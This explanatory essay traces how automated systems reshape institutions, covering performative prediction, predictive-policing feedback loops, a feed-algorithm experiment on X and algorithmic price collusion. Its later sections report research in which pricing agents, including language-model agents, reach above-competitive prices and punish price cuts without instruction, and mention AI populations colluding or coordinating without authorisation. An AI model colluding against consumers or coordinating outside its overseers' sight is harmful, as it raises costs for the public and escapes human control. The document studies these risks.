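# Human understanding and steering of institutional change driven by automated systems

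## Institutions, unintended order and what steering requires

Much of the change in markets, courts, schools and public agencies comes from separate decisions that no one coordinates. Automated systems play a growing part in those decisions. Software sets prices, ranks job applicants and sorts benefit claims, and some of it carries out whole tasks on a person's behalf. When many landlords let similar software recommend their rents, rents across a city can shift even though no landlord intended it. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists study how such changes happen and whether people can still direct them.

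An older and smaller case, without computers, shows the full course of a change that nobody chose. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to Sevettijärvi, in Finland, and used it for fishing trips. The Skolt, a Sámi people who lived by herding reindeer, soon replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles so they could work faster. Drawing on a study by Pertti Pelto, the political theorist Langdon Winner describes what happened next in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). With snowmobiles the herders could do the yearly roundup in one operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals close together. The reindeer went wild, and after that only an organised party of snowmobiles could corral them. The herds shrank as fertility fell, possibly because the stampedes strained pregnant females. The machines were also expensive to buy and run, and many families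 sold their stock and eventually left herding altogether. A highly egalitarian society became divided into winners and losers, some people became wage labourers, and there was unemployment for the first time.

### Terms

An institution is a lasting set of formal rules, informal norms and organisations that shapes how people act together. The first two parts of this definition come from the economic historian Douglass North, whose *Institutions* (1991) counts constitutions, laws and property rights as formal rules, and taboos, customs, traditions and codes of conduct as informal constraints. His Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), adds how people enforce both, and distinguishes institutions, the rules of the game, from organisations such as firms, parties and unions, which are the players. *What Are Institutions?* (2006), by the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, defines institutions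 more broadly as systems of established and prevalent social rules, which include firms, language, money and table manners. The broader sense suits automation better, because new software often changes who does what inside a firm or an agency long before anyone amends a law. Hodgson also holds that a law everyone ignores is not a rule, so an institution can change a great deal while its statutes stay the same.

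An automated system is software that makes or shapes decisions with little human judgement in each case. The term covers fixed formulas for benefit payments, statistical models that learn from data, and AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools and communicating.

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its later input. A reinforcing loop amplifies the original change. For example, snowmobiles made the reindeer wild, which made snowmobiles indispensable for herding them. A balancing loop counteracts the original change. When tin is short, for instance, its price rises, so buyers use less and the shortage eases.

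The loop's strength matters as much as its direction. Suppose that each trip round the loop returns a fixed fraction *g* of the previous change. The total change from an initial push of 1 is then 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) for any *g* between −1 and 1. The loop doubles the push when *g* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *g* is 0.9. When *g* is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the change continues until something outside the loop stops it. When *g* is −0.5, the loop is balancing and reduces the push to two-thirds of its original size. Real institutions have no constant *g*, but the arithmetic shows that change in a reinforcing loop need not grow without limit, and that a loop that has been harmless for years can become serious when something strengthens it moderately.

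Hodgson finds reinforcing feedback in institutions generally. Rules shape behaviour, repeated behaviour becomes habit, and shared habits keep the rules in force. This helps explain why institutions last and why a new practice is hard to remove once people are used to it.

Unintended institutional change is a lasting change in rules, roles or norms that results from the actions of people or machines but that nobody designed. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) warn against reading institutional change into every altered habit. They discuss a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles. Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to take turns giving way, even after the experimenters switched it off. The drivers had carried a habit from one situation to the next, but for a social norm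 to form, people would also have to expect the behaviour of one another, and later encounters would have to reinforce it.

Yasseri and colleagues also describe a hypothetical workplace in which an AI system recommends how to divide up the work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. In another, the recommendations are default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. The same software has much more influence over staff in the second arrangement. A manager could deliberately order the move from the first arrangement to the second. But the institution can also change without anyone designing it, if staff stop questioning the recommendations because questions take time, and newcomers learn that following them is how the office runs.

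### Order that nobody designed

Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon establishments which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". His examples include the first man to claim a field for himself and his heirs, who did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, and the first to follow a leader, who set an example of permanent subordination that the greedy would use to seize his possessions. For Ferguson, unplanned order included oppression as well as law. He also distrusted stories that credit a Romulus or a Lycurgus with designing institutions that grew out of circumstances and existing practice. He thought people believe these stories because it is simplest to picture a state as one person's work. The same habit can mislead people into looking for a culprit when a change has none.

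The sociologist Robert Merton's article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) lists five causes of such consequences. People may not know what will follow from an act. They may make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any other. They may hold values that demand the act whatever comes of it. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it concerns, so that events take another course. Only the first two are plainly shortages of knowledge or skill in reasoning. A good forecast might have helped the first Skolt buyers of snowmobiles, but it would have done less for a family deciding whether to buy one when the neighbours already had and the next roundup was coming.

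In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) admired unplanned order. In his example, a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise. Makers of substitutes adjust, as do makers of substitutes for those substitutes, although hardly any of them know which event raised the price. Hayek argued that no central planner could do as well, because the relevant facts are scattered among people who know their own time and place, and many of those facts never enter statistics. He thought that if someone had invented the price system, people would acclaim it as one of the great triumphs of the human mind. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain of its advantages, such as people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge, not that it was the best conceivable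 order.

Calling a process unintended describes only its origin, since institutions can serve people well or harm them whether they were unplanned or carefully planned. Anyone who proposes to intervene has to identify a harm and give some reason to expect that the intervention will leave people better off, since it will have unplanned effects too.

North was far less hopeful than Hayek about how often unplanned order turns out well. He argued that individuals typically act on incomplete information and mental models that are often wrong, and that the feedback they receive is usually too weak to correct them. Those with bargaining power write the formal rules, mostly to suit themselves. He therefore thought that nearly efficient markets were exceptional in the economy and impossible to find in politics. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The users of tin in Hayek's example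 respond well because each of them watches a different part of the economy and the price conveys what they see. The argument for leaving the process alone weakens if the separate observers are removed or the price signal is distorted, and automation can do either. If thousands of firms take their decisions from one program, for example, far fewer independent judgements go into the result.

### Machines that outrun their makers

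The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* had set out a common theory of control and communication in living things and machines, raised a different worry. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that reviewed past games and changed the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could play markedly better than its programmer.

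Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, come to understand everything such a machine does, but he argued that they may do so only long after it has finished its task. Criticism that comes so late prevents nothing, just as a driver with slow reactions hits the wall before he brakes. Wiener also saw that some processes are too slow for one person to follow. Fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so an individual scientist can contemplate only a small part of the process he serves. Institutions under automation combine both problems, since individual decisions may pass too quickly for anyone to inspect, while the change they add up to may take longer than most people keep watching.

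Wiener wrote mainly about a machine and its operator, while Winner described a condition of whole societies that he called technological drift. Many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, and the means of guiding the result hardly exist. Under pluralism, the standard American theory of democracy, people perceive their interests, organise around them and bargain. Winner argued that with technical change, people often discover they had something at stake only after the effects have taken hold, when they can ask for little besides compensation.

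As a remedy, political scientists of the time favoured more research on the impacts of technology and efforts to mobilise the groups whose interests it would affect. Winner was not persuaded. He granted that some consequences cannot be foreseen, but argued that people could have foreseen and limited the rising noise of cities and did neither. He thought this was because modern societies expect technology to have effects beyond those they intend. They welcome the good surprises and accept the bad ones as unavoidable, so hardly anyone builds precautions into the original plan. He relied on examples and the history of ideas, and did not try to count how many unintended changes resemble city noise and how many resemble the reindeer. His argument still casts serious doubt on any programme to regain control through better information, because people who have the information may prefer not to act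 on it.

### Understanding a process and being able to change it

Wiener borrowed a comparison from neurology in which control fails for two different reasons. A paralysed patient cannot stand because he cannot move his limbs. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand either, because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

The owner of a bottle factory in the same article has the second problem, since he can change the process but does not understand it. He has programmed the plant for maximum productivity and could stop it on any day, but he does not know that he should. By the time he finds out, six months of unsalable bottles may have bankrupted him. Ferguson describes the reverse case, in which people in ages of "extensive reflection" acknowledge the many inconveniences of their institutions but still cannot break loose from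 custom. Similarly, a Skolt family that fully understood the snowmobile's effects by 1970 could not have reversed them, because one household going back to skis would not have tamed a herd.

The choice of remedy depends on whether people lack knowledge or the means to act. Publishing how a scoring system works may help people who could change it but do not know that they should. It does not help people who already know this but have no means of acting. An off switch gives them a way to stop the system, but it does not help people who do not know that anything is wrong.

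### Five conditions for steering

Steering means deliberately changing the direction of a process and checking that it has changed. Knowledge and power are not enough, because several people with different interests are usually involved and time is short. Steering requires five conditions to hold.

1. Notice the process. Somebody has to see that a change is under way while each step still looks ordinary. The first snowmobile owners could see that they travelled faster; the loss of tame herds built up over many seasons of small decisions.

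2. Trace its cause. People need to know enough about what drives the change to choose where to act, though they can do without a complete theory. Herders who blamed wolves for the shrinking herds would have hunted wolves and kept the stampedes.

3. Agree on an aim. Those with a say have to settle what would count as an improvement, and they may first have to settle who gets a say. Skolt families who had mastered the snowmobile had reason to like the new order, and those who had sold their animals had reason to hate it.

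4. Hold a lever that works. Somebody must have the power to act on the cause, and the action must still have the desired effect after everyone has responded to it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper on rules for populations of AI systems, gives examples of levers that can misfire: an obligation to return favours may encourage the systems to farm credit or collude, and transparency may make unauthorised coordination easier as well as accountability. Rules that work singly may also behave differently in combination. The paper therefore treats monitoring and revision as part of the design of an institution, for the same reason that steering includes a check on the result.

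5. Act before the change is irreversible. A change can become physically impossible to undo, or merely so expensive that nobody tries, for instance because the people who knew the old way of working have gone. Fears of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of power, concern this condition at the scale of whole societies.

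Deliberate steering fails if any one of the five conditions is not met, though people may still make the right change by luck. Time spent meeting one condition also leaves less for the others. While a regulator spends months tracing a cause, or a parliament spends months agreeing on an aim, the change becomes harder to reverse. Preparing a lever in advance can therefore partly make up for a slow diagnosis. Where a balancing loop is working well, as in the market for tin, a process can correct itself although nobody involved meets even the second condition. The difficult cases are those in which the loop is reinforcing, or in which a balancing loop that people relied on has stopped working without their noticing.

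## How predictions change the thing they predict

Lenders, hospitals and police forces act on predictions from statistical models, and the results of their actions become data for the next versions of those models. Merton had already observed that a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Computer scientists call such predictions performative, and they have worked out some of the conditions under which the cycle of prediction, action and retraining stabilises.

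The first example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is a bank that uses its records of past loans to fit a model estimating each applicant's risk of default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high estimated risk, and some who could have managed lower payments default as a result. Their defaults enter the records, and when the bank retrains the model, similar applicants get higher risk estimates than before. The records are accurate, but they don't show how the same people would have fared at the lower rate.

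The loop can also be a balancing one. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and the jam may never form.

### When retraining settles down

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on its predictions. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on a case z. A model can then be best in two senses.

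A stable point, θₛ, has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ).

An optimal point, θₒ, has the lowest average loss when each candidate faces the data that it would produce:

θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

A bank at a stable point gets the same model each time it retrains. Another model might have done better with the borrower population that its use would have created, but the bank cannot learn this from its own data.

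Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call the data distribution D(θ) ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance *d* shifts the distribution by at most ε*d*. They measure the shift as the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function's minimum curvature, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, the distance shrinks every time and retraining converges to a single stable point. At or above that threshold, it can fail to converge.

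Suppose the average outcome is 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast, and each retraining sets θ to the last average. For squared-error loss, the strong convexity constant γ and the smoothness constant β are both 2, so the forecast converges if the coefficient on θ, here 0.5, is below 1.

| Retraining | Forecast, coefficient 0.5 | Forecast, coefficient 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
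| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Later | approaches 20 | grows without limit |

The coefficient *g* is the fraction that each trip round a feedback loop returns, so the limit in the first case is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. At 20 the forecast is right on average, so an accuracy check finds nothing wrong, but the outcome is twice the 10 it would have been without a forecast. Searching for the optimal point does not reveal the doubling either, because 20 is both the optimal and the stable point if random variation around the average does not depend on the forecast. To see the doubling, an analyst needs a period or a comparable group without the forecast. *Performative Prediction* leaves the no-forecast case out of its framework, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, so the framework cannot define the effect of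 deploying a model. The owner of the forecast could withdraw it at any time, but noticing, the first of the five conditions for steering, is not met here.

The optimal forecast can be more troubling than the stable one. Suppose each person in a group has a 70% chance of some outcome, and each percentage point of forecast above 50% raises the true chance by 0.2 points. By the formulas in *Performative Prediction*, the stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance it produces. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 83%, although it raises the true chance only to about 77%. It overstates the chance, but its error is smaller because it moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who rewards accuracy alone may therefore reward a model for making people more predictable.

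Economists once doubted that public forecasts could be accurate, and Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they would defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, even when outcomes respond to them abruptly. It also proves that a forecast can pass every test of whether it matches outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them. Suppose that a bank run is certain whenever forecasters call it certain, and has an even chance whenever they put it at 50%. Both forecasts match the frequency of runs, but the first, which is never wrong, ruins the bank. Forecasters cannot use accuracy to settle which forecast to publish,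 so someone has to decide what outcome they want.

### Accurate models that do harm

A medical prediction model can be accurate and still shorten patients' lives when a hospital acts on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with a good forecast. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who benefited most from radiotherapy because such tumours respond better to it. They die sooner without it, so the difference in survival between the two groups widens and the model becomes better at separating survivors from non-survivors.

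A fall in accuracy doesn't reliably indicate harm either, because the meaning of a change in accuracy depends on whom the hospital treated before. If the hospital had treated nobody, and the model had led it to start treating patients with a good forecast, the same improvement in accuracy would have meant that the treatment was helping them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, which makes it useless for choosing treatments. Their results hold for a simple setting with two groups of patients and a uniform earlier policy, and they did not count how many hospital models behave this way. But they show that the usual practice of monitoring a model's accuracy and updating the model when accuracy drops can keep a harmful model in use and remove a helpful one.

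Decisions based on a prediction can also prevent the collection of data that would show the prediction is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes some transplant patients from treatment with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, because their chance of survival is below 10%. If the machine later improved, doctors would not find out that these patients could now benefit, since none of them would receive the treatment.

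### Patrols and recorded crime

The best-known case of missing data comes from police patrols. In the 2010s Los Angeles and other American cities used PredPol, a program later called Geolitica, to choose where to send officers. It assumes that a crime, somewhat like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a time. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

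*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with an urn. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. The urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. The officer can record crime only in that area, and if they find one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

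If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls, which represent A, settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so it doesn't reveal that the areas are alike. If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the officer eventually goes only to B, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would go there about 52% of the time. This happens because each step adds the difference in crime rates to a record that already reflects it. When B's black balls make up half the urn, 11 new black balls arrive for every 10 red ones. When they make up 60%, about 62% of the new balls are black. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising.

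The police can make the correction because they know where they sent their officers. If A gets 90% of the patrols and both areas have the same crime rate, officers will find nine times as many crimes in A as in B. Dividing each area's count by its share of patrols removes the difference. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records. After each discovery they draw a second ball, and they add the new one only if the two colours differ. If the patrol shares are *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B, and the crime rates are λ(A) and λ(B), the chance of adding a red ball is *p* × λ(A) × (1 − *p*), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *p*) × λ(B) × *p*. The patrol shares cancel, so the new balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates.

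The correction was tested on the Oakland data, using the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn model sent all of them there, while the corrected one came close to the right share. In simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected patrol shares varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right value. The police can apply the correction to the data without looking inside the software, so in this case they can trace the cause and act on it.

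Reweighting by patrols corrects only the bias that patrols create. Crimes that residents report do not depend on where officers go, and they dampen the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* gives A 46.4% of patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. This calculation assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, which found that models trained on victims' reports predict too few hot spots where victims seldom go to the police. Reweighting by patrols cannot correct for those missing reports. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) adds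 that newer patrol software draws on several sources besides arrests, so a remedy for arrest data covers only part of the problem.

Evidence from actual patrols is more favourable to the software, though it concerns a different question. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarises a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Property crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol was 7.4% lower when patrols followed the algorithm than when they followed human analysts. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests from the same experiments and found no significant difference in racial and ethnic make-up between the two kinds of patrol. George Mohler, whose model underlies PredPol, worked on both studies. Semsar and colleagues object that the comparison of arrests did not track where police concentrated after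 the software had been in use for a long time, which is where a runaway loop would appear. The analysts are also a weak baseline for detecting a loop, because they too may choose places by looking at recorded crime.

Semsar and colleagues tested that suspicion in a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore. Conventional hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to find areas with much recorded crime, also developed a feedback loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking could reverse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods. The loop therefore amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, and a city cannot assume that its imbalance will resemble Oakland's. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still lists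 feedback among the risks of hot-spot prediction. It cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that neighbourhoods that were not mostly White often received many times more predictions. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so could differences in crime or in how often it is reported.

### A measured loop on a social network

Recommender systems choose what people see and then learn from how people respond. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues measured part of this loop in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The final sample was 4,965 people, about three-quarters of whom had used the algorithmic feed before.

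Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those whose accounts the researchers could examine, 11.7% of the people who switched followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no detectable effect on party identification or hostility between the parties. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views or on the kinds of accounts people followed.

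Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. The algorithm thereby changed what appeared in the chronological feed, which does not use it. The researchers could see what that feed would contain for a smaller group that installed a browser extension. In this group, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm than for people who had never switched.

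Switching the algorithm off therefore changes how posts are selected but leaves its earlier effects in place. Users can still reverse those effects by unfollowing accounts, but they would first have to know that the algorithm had influenced their choices, and the researchers needed a randomised experiment to establish that. The mechanism is somewhat uncertain because people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The results also come from only one platform in one summer.

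The experiment did not follow the algorithm's retraining on the changed behaviour. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated that step with Amazon shopping data, retraining several recommenders on the purchases their suggestions led to. Each customer's purchases became more varied, while customers as a group concentrated on fewer, more popular items. A shopper who looked only at her own basket would conclude that choice was widening, so people inside such a loop may be badly placed to see its overall effect. Whether real shops show the same pattern remains to be measured.

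### When everyone else adapts

In all these models, the response to a prediction follows a fixed rule. The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when those who respond are also learning. It uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes that a system's deployment causes in its environment because others adapt to the system. A seasonal change in demand would be exogenous, since it would have happened without the system.

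People, institutions and other algorithms adapt to predictive systems. People change their habits and skills. For example, writers accept the phrases that auto-complete offers, and the next version then trains on more uniform text. Institutions change their rules, as universities did when they revised honour codes and required students to submit work to plagiarism detectors. Other algorithms change too, including pricing programs that learn from one another.

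Trivedi and colleagues conclude from this that aggressive optimisation undermines itself. The harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster others change the behaviour behind those patterns. The proof requires that others respond in their own best interest, that their responses vary smoothly with the system's policy, that a change in policy would improve the system's results if nobody else responded, and that the responses hurt the system. If the responses are strong enough, a change that improves results on past data makes results in use worse. Suppose a more aggressive policy directly gains 3 units. If the responses take away 2, the system still gains 1. The policy undermines itself only if they take away more than 3.

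The argument depends mostly on the fourth condition, which often fails. The condition fits opponents, such as loan applicants who rearrange their credit lines to look safer. But Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the applicants' response is mild enough, retraining settles close to the best result the bank could achieve, so adaptation shrinks the gain without reversing it. In other cases the response helps the system. More uniform writing is easier for auto-complete to predict, and users of X became more engaged. Trivedi and colleagues count the loss of skill among users of navigation and writing software as a sign of self-undermining. By their definition, this loss would have to reduce the software's performance in use, but people who can no longer find their way without navigation software have more reason to use it.

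Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very good model could not include everyone's adaptations, because deployment creates situations without precedent in the data, people react to being predicted, and there are too many combinations of responses to compute. Perdomo weakens the second reason by proving that forecasts can stay calibrated while people react to them, but the proof requires the same forecast to provoke the same response each time. If an insurer reuses last year's scoring formula, drivers have had a year to learn it and may respond differently. The first reason therefore still holds wherever people keep learning.

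The claim therefore holds for some optimising systems but not all. This matters for steering because an operator who is hurt by adaptation sees performance fall and has a motive to find the cause. If adaptation instead helps the operator and harms someone else, performance holds up or improves, and the people harmed have to notice the problem themselves, usually without access to the data or control of the model.

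## How pricing algorithms can raise prices without an agreement

Suppose two competing shops each use a program that sets a price, records the sales and adjusts the price. Each program learns from a market that includes the other program. If both settle on high prices, the shops earn more at their customers' expense. When pricing software holds prices above the competitive level, it is called algorithmic collusion, whether or not the firms have an agreement.

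### Competitive and monopoly prices

At the competitive price, no firm could earn more by changing its price while its rivals kept theirs. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge to maximize their combined profit.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, study a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If one firm charges *p* and the other charges *r*, the share of potential customers who buy from the first is

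e^(8 − 4*p*) / (e^(8 − 4*p*) + e^(8 − 4*r*) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula yields both benchmark prices, and the table also includes the price halfway between them.

| Both firms charge | Profit of each firm per potential customer | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 94% |
| 1.70 (halfway) | 0.304 | 87% |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 73% |

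Both firms earn more at a price of 1.70 than at 1.47, but either could earn even more in a single round by undercutting the other. A firm that cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.57 while its rival stays at 1.70 earns 0.321, a gain of 0.017 for that round. Normally this temptation brings prices down. But suppose the cut leads both firms to charge 1.47 in the next round. The firm that made the cut then earns 0.223, which is 0.081 less than if it had left its price alone. That one-round loss is almost five times what it gained from the cut.

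### The simulation that started the debate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs into a market of this kind. Q-learning is a method of trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation, and the situation here is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round the program revises the entry for the price it has just charged. With the settings that Conjeaud and colleagues use, the rule is

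new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation).

Because of the 0.95, the program counts profits in the next round almost as heavily as present ones, so it can learn that cutting its price now reduces its profits later. It usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

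(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If both firms charge 1.70, the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or 71%. The firms collect 71% of the extra profit even though the price has risen only halfway to the monopoly level, because profit changes little near its peak. The index therefore makes a price rise look larger than it is.

The average index in the simulations was between about 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly the old level. Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, and human cartels use it to discipline their members. Nobody had programmed this behavior, and the two programs interacted only through their prices. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning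 Algorithms* that an investigator who read the source code would find no intent to collude.

### Timing and information

The programs in that simulation changed their prices at the same time, which shops seldom do. Conjeaud and colleagues let each program update at random times and varied both the probability that the other would update at the same time and what the programs could observe.

Programs that observe nothing about their rival can still drift into high prices if they update at the same time. Both do well while both charge a high price. Eventually one tries a low price at random and earns more, the other follows, and profits fall for both. Each program keeps a table with a value for each price, and revises only the value of the price it has charged. The value of the low price therefore falls, while the high price keeps its old, higher value. Once the low price's value has fallen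 far enough in both tables, both programs return to the high price and the cycle starts again. If they update at separate times, the first to return to the high price earns little because its rival is still charging the low one. With fully independent timing, the outcome was close to competitive.

Programs given the rival's average price since their own last update also needed frequent joint updates to collude. Programs given the rival's current price colluded even when they never updated together, still earning high profits and retaliating against price cuts.

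This complicates policies meant to help shoppers. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, and to publish them through FuelWatch. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies find that prices rose and that the stations colluded tacitly. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at any time, and there publishing them strengthened competition. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could show sellers only prices averaged over time, and that regulators could restrict the automatic copying of rivals' prices from websites. Both measures are hard to enforce if customers can still see current prices, because sellers can see them too.

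Sellers that see rivals' prices can still end up competing. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compare sellers who estimate demand from their own price alone with sellers who include competitors' prices. When every seller ignored the others and experimented too little, three runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between. Sellers who included competitors' prices learned the true demand and brought the market to the competitive outcome. They also earned more than sellers who ignored their rivals, so a firm has no good reason to ignore rivals' prices in the hope of collusion. These results differ from those for Q-learning programs, which weigh later rounds, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers maximise only their next-round revenue and so do not account for retaliation.

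### What sceptics dispute

Some economists doubt that Q-learning programs collude at all, and Conjeaud and colleagues review several of their objections. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs respond to price rises in the same way as to price cuts, even after settling on prices below the competitive level, so it is doubtful that the response should be called "punishment". Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to the programs' failure to experiment long enough to learn that undercutting is profitable. Better algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs trained in one setting did not price collusively when moved to another.

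The last objection is serious because the programs learn slowly. Conjeaud and colleagues gave each program a million updates. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 114 years to make that many, so a firm would have to train the program in a simulated market first and then hope that what it learned carried over to the real one.

Language models remove this obstacle because they need no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave such models written instructions and a record of past prices and asked them to set the next price. Pairs of these agents reached above-competitive prices within a few hundred rounds. Prices depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. They were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival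 brings more sales. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' written reasoning about avoiding price wars. A shopkeeper who asks only for good long-term profits might therefore get collusive prices without wanting or knowing about them.

### Petrol stations and apartments

Field evidence is scarce, partly because firms seldom say what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how often they changed prices and how quickly they responded to neighbours. Because a station might adopt the software when its local market was already changing, the researchers used decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which affect whether a station adopts but should not depend on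 local conditions.

Among stations that adopted pricing software, margins rose only at those with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and a 2020 version of the study put that increase at 28%. Better demand forecasting should also help a station with no competitors, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened. However, the researchers could not inspect the software, and they could not tell whether separate programs had learned to avoid price wars or whether rivals had bought the same product from the same supplier.

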